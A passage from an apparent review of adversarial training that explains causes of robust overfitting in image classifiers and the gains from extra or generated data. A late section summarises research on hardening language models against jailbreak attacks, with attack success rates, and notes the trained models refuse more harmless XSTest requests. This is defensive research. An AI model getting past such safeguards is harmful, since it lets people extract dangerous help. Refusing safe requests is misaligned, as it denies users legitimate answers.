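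Nobody has verified that the final networks are equilibria. On the learner's side, training ends at weights where the measured loss is low, and no one checks whether other weights would do better. On the adversary's side, PGD can miss perturbations that a stronger attack finds. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the early-stopped networks of Rice and colleagues from a reported 58% to 53.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 28.1% to 19.0% on CIFAR-100. Across 49 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 points. These results are on test data, but PGD can miss perturbations of training images too.

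PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that even a perfect search for this maximum can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose there are ten classes and two available perturbations. The first leaves the correct class at 11%, one wrong class at 9% and the other eight at 10% each, so the network still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 2.21. The second gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the network makes an error, but the loss is only 0.71. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

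Robey and colleagues therefore let the adversary maximize the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the learner still minimizes cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They report that this training removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the overfitting to the usual choice of loss. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the method's last checkpoint was much more robust than those of standard methods, but the methods performed comparably with early stopping. The new objective thus made the stopping time less important without clearly producing a better classifier.

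Rice and colleagues measured their checkpoints with PGD, so a stronger attack could also change the shape of the learning curves. If later checkpoints are less robust than earlier ones to PGD but equally robust to other attacks, PGD exaggerates the rise in error. Lee and Chung's student models provide a partial check at the end of training. Models trained with the uncertain teacher were 12.5 points more robust under 20-step PGD than those trained with the confident teacher. PGD overstated the difference, but most of it remained under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, at 9.9 points.

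## Experiments on what causes robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on new data falls late in training even when it is measured with AutoAttack, and researchers have proposed several causes. Most of them used much the same setup, training a ResNet-18 or a close variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from this setup, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

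### A lower learning rate and false associations

Some patterns in images help to predict the class but are so faint that an adversary can add or reverse them within its radius. Researchers call them non-robust features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, argue that robust overfitting begins when the network memorizes such patterns in the altered training images. For dogs and cats, their account runs as follows:

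1. Early in training, PGD adds faint cat-like patterns to a training image of a dog, and the network calls it a cat. The network can't fit many such images, so its robustness levels off.
2. A cut in the learning rate lets the network make finer adjustments. It now fits the altered dog, and in doing so learns to associate those cat-like patterns with the label "dog".
3. On new data, an attacker can exploit the false association. Adding more cat-like patterns to a picture of a cat may be enough to make the network answer "dog".

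The timing of the decline supports the second step. When Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 for up to 1,000 epochs, robust test accuracy did not decline. Whenever they cut the rate, accuracy fell immediately, and larger cuts produced larger declines. Under the gradual cosine and linear schedules that Rice and colleagues had also tried, the decline began after about epoch 130.

They also collected altered training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. Without a cut, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With the cut, they classified most correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.

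However, leaving the learning rate at 0.1 also keeps the network from reaching its lowest robust test error, which came shortly after the first rate cut in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. Without that cut, the network fits the training attacks poorly throughout, so any account in which fitting them does harm predicts the same result.

The third step implies a more specific prediction. If the network often misclassified training images of dogs as cats before the cut, it should misclassify more test images of cats as dogs after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes after the cut and almost none without it. Errors between pairs of classes also became much more symmetric. One measure of asymmetry fell from at least 350 before the cut to at most 150 by the end. But a simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Fitting the dogs that the network used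 to misclassify as cats moves the boundary between the classes towards the cats, so more cats end up on the wrong side, whatever patterns the network relies on.

Another test favours false associations over a simple shift of the boundary as the explanation. Wang and colleagues took attacked test images that fooled later networks and gave them to the epoch 60 network. As the later networks overfit more, the epoch 60 network recognized the attacker's target class in fewer of the images that fooled them. So when an attack late in training made the network classify a cat as a dog, the altered image contained little that the epoch 60 network would have classified as a dog.

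They also planted non-robust patterns in the training images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, and trained the network from epoch 100 for ten more epochs. Stronger patterns led to lower test robustness, and the drop was much larger when the learning rate was cut. Since the planted patterns made the training images easier to classify than the test images, other accounts of memorization would also predict some drop.

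When Wang and colleagues varied the radius of the training attack from 0 to 20/255, overfitting was most severe near 10/255. They argue that a weak attack creates few misleading patterns, while a very strong one creates images that the network can't fit even at a low learning rate.

They describe the level period before the learning rate cut as a balance between the two players. The players are balanced only in the sense that gradient descent with large steps makes no further progress against PGD. They are not close to an equilibrium of the training game, because the learner can still lower its robust training risk a great deal, and does so after the cut.

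### What rebalancing changes

Wang and colleagues propose ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT), which limits how closely the network can fit the attacks after the learning rate is cut. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 instead of 10, keeps a running average of the weights, and penalizes the current network when its predictions differ from those of the averaged one. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end of training. With ReBAT, it was 51.1% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end.

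The smaller cut accounts for most of the improvement at the end of training. Weight averaging with the usual tenfold cut ended at 43.8%, while weight averaging with the smaller cut and no penalty ended at 50.6%.

ReBAT fits the training sample less closely than standard adversarial training does. Under PGD rather than AutoAttack, its final robust accuracy on training images was about 65%, compared with more than 80% for standard training, and its robust generalization gap was about 9 points, compared with about 35. The learner therefore ended further from solving the training game but closer to solving the population game.

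A stronger attacker also helped, but less. Wang and colleagues raised the training radius to 12/255 after the first cut and averaged the weights. This network ended at 47.7%, about 4 points above averaging alone, but at the best checkpoint its accuracy on unperturbed images was 78.2% instead of 83.5%.

### Labels that demand too much confidence

A one-hot label assigns a probability of 100% to one class. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that this is often too confident for an altered image. If a picture of a cat lies close to the boundary with dogs, its worst perturbation may look ambiguous, yet training still pushes the network towards complete certainty that it is a cat. They propose that memorizing these labels causes robust overfitting. This differs from the label noise that Sanyal and colleagues studied, because the human annotations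 may be correct.

Dong, Xu and colleagues first tested whether a network can memorize attacked training images by training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. With TRADES, it reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, which they attribute to abrupt changes in its gradient. It did converge when they started with the loss on unperturbed images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones, so the failure came from the algorithm rather than a lack of capacity.

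Their direct evidence for the label hypothesis is weaker. Overfitting did not occur at small radii, where one-hot labels should be more appropriate, but many other accounts predict that too. They also found that two independently trained networks largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Difficulty therefore depends on the images and not just on the random initialization, but this doesn't show that the hard images' labels cause the overfitting.

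Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalizes departures from it. Robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the end of training. The penalty softens the labels, but it also ties the network to its earlier predictions, which hinders any sudden fitting of hard images after the learning-rate cut.

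Label smoothing is a more direct test because it moves some probability from the correct class to the others, by the same amount for every image. In the comparison by Dong, Xu and colleagues, robust accuracy still fell by 4.6 points after the best checkpoint with label smoothing, compared with 5.9 points without it. Lee and Chung provide similar evidence from self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. A teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the student, while a teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. Both teachers supplied soft labels, so softness alone is not enough, and the probabilities the labels assign for hard images seem to matter more.

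### Which training images do the damage

If certain images cause the decline, removing them should prevent it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by the share of epochs in which the network classified them correctly under attack. They call the lowest-ranked images low-quality, although inspection suggested that most were ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

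They then split CIFAR-10 into a better and a worse half, each with the same number of images per class. Adversarial training on the better half produced high robustness and almost no robust overfitting, unlike adversarial training on the worse half. But with ordinary training, the worse half gave higher accuracy. Hard images are therefore useful for ordinary training even though they can harm adversarial training.

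Removing images gradually, starting with the worst, gave a similar result. With standard adversarial training, removing about 30% of the images eliminated overfitting. With TRADES, it took about 50%. Removing the same number at random usually left overfitting prominent. Under standard adversarial training, discarding up to 40% of CIFAR-10, starting with the worst images, lowered robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by less than one point. Removing only the very worst images raised it slightly.

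This is one of the strongest interventions in the literature because random removal controls for sample size. A smaller sample overfitted less, which also complicates the idea that robust overfitting is just a shortage of data. But the ranking comes from the network's own training record, and the lowest-ranked images are by definition those it rarely fits, so the experiment identifies the images involved without explaining why fitting them hurts.

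Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images separately. When they first cut the learning rate, robust accuracy on the hardest images began to rise just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall, while accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they trained for 100 epochs and then either dropped the hard images or continued with the full set. Dropping them raised robust test accuracy, and the gain was larger than in ordinary training.

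A logistic classifier shows why attacks give hard examples more influence. Ignoring the length of the input, an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. If an attack lowers every score by 1, this factor rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy example with a score of 5, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard one with a score of 1. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this comparison and propose smoothing each label in proportion to the example's difficulty, so that training can still use the hard images.

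In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They removed training data according to its current loss under attack. Removing high-loss data around epoch 100 did not eliminate robust overfitting, but removing low-loss data from the start did. They present this as evidence against Dong, Xu and colleagues' view that high-loss data cause the problem.

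Another of their experiments narrows the disagreement. They separated data whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut from data whose loss became small only afterwards, and the second group caused most of the overfitting. If an image was hard at epoch 90 but the network had memorized it by epoch 150, Dong, Xu and colleagues count it as hard, while Yu and colleagues count it as small-loss. It remains unclear why removing large-loss images at epoch 100 did not help. Perhaps the images whose loss became small after the cut came mostly from the middle of the loss range.

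Leaving out an image whenever its loss is below a threshold also stops the network from fitting any image more closely than that. The ablation therefore shows that close fitting is harmful, but not that particular images cause the harm.

Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which raises the loss of any training image that falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class, so "small loss" includes images that the network barely gets right. One version multiplies the loss of these images, and another perturbs the network's weights to make them harder to fit. The two versions had very different results:

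| Method | Best, 20-step PGD | Final, 20-step PGD | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| MLCAT with scaled losses | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| MLCAT with perturbed weights | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Scaling the losses eliminated robust overfitting and improved accuracy when measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack the network was much less robust than the one from standard training. A stable learning curve is therefore poor evidence for a proposed cause unless the network also withstands stronger attacks.

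### Features shared between classes

Because cars and trucks both have wheels, a wheel can help a network rule out cats and birds, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, networks learn such shared features early and discard them later, because one-hot labels penalize any probability given to the wrong class. The network then relies on features unique to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof, so an attacker has fewer cues to overcome.

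To measure this, the paper splits a class's score into each feature's contribution in the network's last layer. It averages these contributions over attacked test images of the class and compares the averages for every pair of classes. The similarity between classes rose until the best checkpoint and fell substantially by the end of training. With distillation from a teacher network, similarity and robustness both changed little after the best checkpoint.

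These comparisons show only correlations. Distillation changes the labels for every image, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping shared features. The measurement also uses attacked images, and the attacks change as the network changes. Wang and colleagues found that attacks late in training contain less of the target class, which could make the classes look less similar. A stronger test would force a network to keep its shared features while it continued to fit the training attacks, then check whether robustness still fell.

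### Flat and sharp solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Flatness is a popular explanation of why some networks generalize better than others, and the curvature measurements by Xu and Zhang, described earlier, are consistent with it. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures across networks trained on true and random labels. Two measures of the size of the weights did not track the robust generalization gap, and neither did the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Flatness with respect to the weights tracked the gap more reliably.

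Two training methods test whether flatness itself prevents overfitting. Weight averaging, which is also part of ReBAT, tends to give a flatter solution. Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second attack to each training step:

1. PGD perturbs the images.
2. The algorithm moves the weights a limited distance in the direction that most increases the loss on those images.
3. It computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original ones.

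Only a solution that stays good when the weights move can achieve a low loss under this procedure. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with the other remedies:

| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% |
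| MLCAT with perturbed weights | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% |

They copied the MLCAT figures from the original paper and ran the other methods themselves. At their best checkpoints, the last four methods differ by at most about one point, which is too little to rank them with confidence on 10,000 test images.

Weight averaging improved the best checkpoint, but accuracy still fell by about 6 points afterwards, slightly more than without averaging. If the network keeps memorizing attacks during training, the average is eventually taken over networks that have memorized them. The flatness gained from averaging is therefore not enough to prevent robust overfitting.

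Weight perturbation nearly eliminated the decline, but it also makes the training data harder to fit. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), a network trained with the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on training data at epoch 200, and just 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5. Yu (2024), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, interprets weight perturbation as compensation for an attack on the images that has become too weak. The success of weight perturbation is equally consistent with the flatness hypothesis and with the view that the network must not fit its training attacks too closely.

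The table also shows that early stopping leaves room for improvement. The best checkpoint from standard training was 3.6 points less robust than the best from ReBAT, although both used the same architecture and training images. The early-stopped network therefore had an excess robust risk of at least 3.6 points, apart from sampling error and as far as AutoAttack can measure it.

### Conflicts between training examples

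Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *AT-Field*, an AAAI paper, whether the training loss converges at all. They treat each training example as a player that tries to change the weights in its own favour. Examples in the same batch share one loss, so gradient descent improves the outcome for them jointly. But the network can represent two examples from different batches almost identically even though their labels differ, and then an update that helps one hurts the other. Attacks make such conflicts more common by moving images towards other classes. Xu and colleagues conclude that training can cycle without converging.

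In their proof, they approximate the losses of two batches by linear functions and assume that these either always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. With more than one weight, most pairs of linear functions do neither. Conflict between batches also doesn't by itself rule out convergence. Suppose one batch has the loss (w − 1)² and another has (w + 1)². If training alternates between them with a learning rate of 0.1, w ends up alternating between about −0.11 and 0.11. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stays within about 0.01 of zero, the point that minimizes the total loss. Cutting the learning rate should therefore reduce this kind of cycling, yet robust overfitting usually begins after a cut.

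An earlier theorem, from *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), gives a sounder example of adversarial training that never converges. A linear learner repeatedly finds the best weights for the current perturbations, and the adversary then finds the worst perturbations for those weights. If the adversary can reverse the relation between a feature and the label, the learner's next weight on that feature cannot keep its sign. Under certain conditions on the data, the weights never converge, even though the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. This happens because the players take turns fully optimizing against each other, so more data would not solve it. Ordinary adversarial training takes small steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

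The AT-Field method pairs each attacked image with the unperturbed training image whose representation in the network is most similar, and trains on both together. Added to a fast single-step training method, it raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.3% to 48.6% and lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 26.6% to 26.5%. Pairing images at random or with the least similar ones did no better than the baseline on CIFAR-10, which suggests that similarity matters. But the CIFAR-10 gain is only about 25 of 10,000 test images.

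These experiments provide little evidence about robust overfitting. Most of the single-step methods that Xu and colleagues compared had the same accuracy at their best and last checkpoints, so there was no decline to prevent. Their theory also concerns a training loss that does not settle, whereas in robust overfitting the training error keeps falling.

### Rival causes and descriptions of one process

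The accounts based on the learning rate, labels, hard images and small losses mostly describe the same process. At a low learning rate, the network starts to fit attacks on images that it previously got wrong, and its robustness on new images falls. The interventions suggest that neither the low rate nor the hard images alone are enough to cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues kept the hard images but left the learning rate high, and robustness did not decline. Dong, Liu and Shang removed the hard images, and overfitting largely disappeared, while networks trained with the same settings on random samples of the same size still overfitted.

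The network must also be able to fit the hard images eventually. Lee and Chung found 8,979 training images that every copy of MobileNet-V2, a small network, misclassified at its most robust epoch. For a wide residual network, the number was 1,559. Yet in experiments by Wang and colleagues, MobileNet-V2 lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint under standard training, while the wide network lost 6.1. The smaller network apparently had less capacity to memorize the images it still misclassified.

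*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* offers a further hint that the remedies act on the same process. Combining weight perturbation with temporal ensembling gave no higher robust accuracy than weight perturbation alone. If the two remedies addressed independent causes, their gains might have added up, although weight perturbation had left little decline in robust accuracy for temporal ensembling to remove.

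How memorization damages robustness is much less certain. False associations, overconfident labels and the loss of shared features could all contribute, since memorizing a misleading pattern and discarding a shared one both help the network fit a one-hot label. The evidence for these mechanisms is mostly correlational. The successful interventions prevent the network from fitting hard images, which prevents every form of damage that such fitting might cause, so they cannot isolate one mechanism.

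Flatness is more of a rival to memorization as an explanation if it means that sharp solutions cause the decline regardless of what the network has memorized. The failure of weight averaging counts against that version. Sharpness could instead be a symptom of memorization, because a network that bends its decision boundary around individual images is likely to be sensitive to small changes in its weights.

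The accounts also disagree about whether the training attack is too strong or too weak. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that it is too strong for the labels, which become less appropriate as the perturbation radius grows, while Wang and colleagues argue that it becomes too weak to stop the network from memorizing. Labels alone don't easily explain why overfitting peaks at a radius near 10/255, because they should keep getting worse at larger radii. The peak fits better with a combined account, in which larger perturbations make the labels more misleading but this causes overfitting only while the network can still fit them.

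## Experiments with more data: unlabelled, synthetic and generated examples

If a shortage of data causes robust overfitting, a larger sample should reduce it and lower the robust error that the network can reach on new data. Removing hard images also reduces robust overfitting, but it hardly improves the network's best checkpoint.

### Training on part of a data set

Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of sample size using random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They trained networks on each subset against attacks of several radii, tested them with 20-step PGD, and kept the best result for each test radius.

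On all three data sets, the networks needed many more training examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off much earlier than robust accuracy. The Gaussian theorems predict this pattern. But all the networks were convolutional and trained in much the same way, so the curves don't show how many examples a better learner would need.

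The thresholding layer that helped on MNIST shows how much the choice of learner matters. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an ordinary network could have learned to threshold. Building the layer in adds no capacity, but the network no longer needs examples to learn thresholding.

### Unlabelled images

A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each input, and checking this does not require knowing the correct answer. Carmon and colleagues therefore added unlabelled images, using a procedure called robust self-training:

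1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, without an adversary.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with an adversary.

In the Gaussian model, a few labels are enough for a first classifier that is right more often than not. The final classifier then averages pseudo-label times input over ñ unlabelled examples. If a pseudo-label is correct with probability q, the weights are roughly

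(2q − 1)·θ + noise of size σ/√ñ in each input.

Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the signal θ but don't change its direction, while the noise shrinks as ñ grows. With q = ⅔, the signal falls to a third, and nine times as many examples restore the original ratio of signal to noise. The proof by Carmon and colleagues guarantees only that a sixth of the signal remains, and their theorem requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the matching theorem requires labelled ones, a factor that is the same in any dimension. The number of labels does not have to grow, so all the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled.

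Irrelevant data increase the number of unlabelled examples the learner needs. If half of the unlabelled examples belong to the two classes and the rest are noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Most images in that collection don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to pick out those that likely did, and they excluded images close to any test image. Under their strongest PGD attack, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%.

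Most of the gain remains under stronger tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists the network at 59.5% under AutoAttack, about 6 points above the AutoAttack score of TRADES given earlier. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks whose robustness they could certify by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. The extra images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, which a weak attack cannot explain.

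SVHN allowed a comparison with true labels, at a radius of 4/255:

| Training data | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

Almost all of the benefit came from the images rather than their labels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images beat the one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The adversary was still essential, because self-training without it on the same extra images gave 96.4% accuracy on unperturbed images but no robustness.

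### Images generated from the training set

The curators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the dataset with images from generative models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With 100 million generated images, a large network reached 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with the previous best of 57.1% without outside data.

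This is surprising because a generator trained on 50,000 images has no other information about the population. The generator, the classifier that labels its output and the adversarial training together form one learning algorithm whose only input is the original sample. The sample therefore contained enough information to train a much more robust classifier than adversarial training alone had produced. A shortage of data in the strict sense of the Gaussian lower bound, where no algorithm could do better, cannot explain those 9 points.

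Gowal and colleagues compared several generators by adding a million images from each to the training data of the same medium-sized network. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of the features a standard network computes from generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match.

| Source of added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
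| A Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.2 | 60.7% |

Even the Gaussian samples, which are coloured blurs, helped slightly when real images made up most of each batch. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but helped less. Its images were somewhat more often closest to a training image than to a test image, while the diffusion model's images were equally often closest to either. Mixup's blends of training images were closest to a training image 90% of the time, which may be why mixup does so little for robustness. Useful images seem to be those that fill the space between the training examples.

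Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and varied the number of generated images while holding training time fixed. These are their AutoAttack results:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
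| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 generated images, which made early stopping unnecessary. Without generated images, the robust generalization gap was nearly 60 points at the end of training. It shrank as the number of generated images grew, because the learner's accuracy against the adversary fell on the training data and rose on test images.

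Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off above 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. The fixed training time must also contribute for the largest sets. Each run processed 20 million images, about 14 million of them generated, so it never used most of a set of 50 million. When they trained the same architecture six times as long with 20 million generated images, it reached 67.3%, again without a late decline.

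That result gives a much tighter lower bound on excess robust risk than the comparisons between training methods. In the matching run without generated images, the network had 54.6% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 44.9% at the end of training. A network of the same architecture can reach 67.3%, so the excess was at least about 13 points with early stopping and 22 points without it, as measured by AutoAttack.

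Diffusion models can also help without supplying extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent gains across data sets. This fits the view that adversarial training extracts too little from existing images.

### When generated data differ from the population

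A game played on generated images approaches the population game for the generator's distribution, which is only an estimate of the true distribution. Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which the difference between the two distributions does no harm. The classifier that supplies the labels must be accurate on all realistic images. If the robust network has limited capacity, the generated distribution must also match the true one. If its capacity is unlimited, the generator only has to produce images from every part of the true distribution some of the time and never produce one that fools the labelling classifier.

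One experiment tested the role of capacity by using BigGAN images in place of the real population. Only 1% of the training images came from BigGAN, covering all ten classes, and the other 99% were Gaussian blurs. The largest network tested was 17 points more robust than the smallest, so a large network can partly make up for a poor generator. In another experiment, imperfect labels did limited damage. The medium-sized network reached 58.2% when the labelling classifier was only 74% accurate, compared with 60.7% when the classifier was 96% accurate.

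Image quality mattered more in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They degraded their diffusion model by giving it fewer steps to refine each image. Cutting the steps from 20 to five raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%. On ImageNet, where realistic images are much harder to generate, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from generated data.

### Scaling laws and the current record

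Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the amount of data, its quality and the size of the network. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted the test loss with

A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The loss combines ordinary and adversarial performance. The first term shrinks to zero as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Worse images raise E and change B, so the formula estimates how much the difference between the generated and true distributions adds to the loss. For one of the best generators, the fitted E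 was 0.56, and the formula predicts 0.48 for a perfect generator. A second formula fitted to the same kind of data gave 0.55 and 0.52, so the size of the added loss is uncertain.

According to the fits, network size and data should increase at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, the best network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%.

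*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), a study of certified robustness, reports that longer training on a fixed data set brought smaller and smaller gains, and that extra data eventually stopped helping networks of a fixed size.

The record has moved little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. The survey appeared in July 2026, but the newest of the 98 entries it covers dates from 2024. The top entry applies *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training, to the 73.7% network. This added the last 1.6 points without any new data. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network, because AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness.

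Further progress through scaling alone looks likely to take a huge amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same. A more efficient algorithm would change it, as better diffusion models already have.

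### Altered images that no longer show their class

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. The humans were on average 25 points less accurate on these images than on the originals. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters recognized its original class, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had changed the image so that most of the humans chose the same wrong class as the network.

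If humans could recognize every image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the plateau in the scaling law. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

In the game, the perturbation set U(x) is too large because it contains images for which x's label is no longer correct. This can raise v, the lowest robust risk that any classifier in the class can reach. More data would bring the learner's robust risk closer to v but could not lower v.

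The match between the two 90% estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack was optimized against the network, so the human score doesn't measure robustness to attacks aimed at people. The raters saw only images that the network had got wrong, and removing invalid images from that group alone can only improve the network's score. Human failure also doesn't prove that every classifier must fail, since images of different classes usually lie much further apart than the attack radius.

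### Harmful requests to language models

The shortage of examples is more obvious for language models. A developer can collect a few hundred harmful requests, but people can phrase each one in countless ways. Hu and colleagues attribute failures on reworded requests to small training sets, so they add generated data. Their method, distributional adversarial training, starts with a list of harmful answers. For each answer, a diffusion language model generates 1,000 requests that might lead to it, and the 16 most effective go into the training set. The training adversary then perturbs the model's internal representation of each request, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

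Hu and colleagues tested two open models from 2024 on 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. The table gives the share for which at least one of five attacks succeeded:

| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training on a fixed set of requests | 88% | 93% |
| Best earlier method | 77% | 75% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 36% | 18% |

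Increasing the number of generated requests per behaviour from one to 16 made Llama3-8B more robust, cutting the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%. However, 16 ineffective requests per behaviour gave less protection than a single effective one. The adversary was still necessary, because without the perturbation step at least one attack succeeded for 88% of behaviours.

A theorem in the paper supports the approach. If the robust loss lies between −M and M, and the generated requests differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of ε, then the robust risks on the two distributions differ by at most 2Mε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the risks differ by at most 0.2. But ε is unknown for natural language, and the theorem compares two whole distributions, so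 it doesn't cover the error from training on only 1,600 generated requests.

The method also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe questions that look dangerous, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as with a fixed training set. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 for the fixed set.

The improvement in robustness comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks, which generates its requests with the same diffusion technique that supplied the training data. Against Llama3-8B trained on the fixed set, that attack succeeded for 88% of behaviours, while none of the other four succeeded for more than 13%. The new method lowered that attack's success rate to 32%. This shows that training on a generator's distribution protects a model against new samples from a similar distribution. Whether the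 protection extends to real users' rewording depends on how closely the generator imitates those users, and the five attacks do not include the simple changes of tense or language that motivated the work.

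## Tests on spam filters and malware detectors

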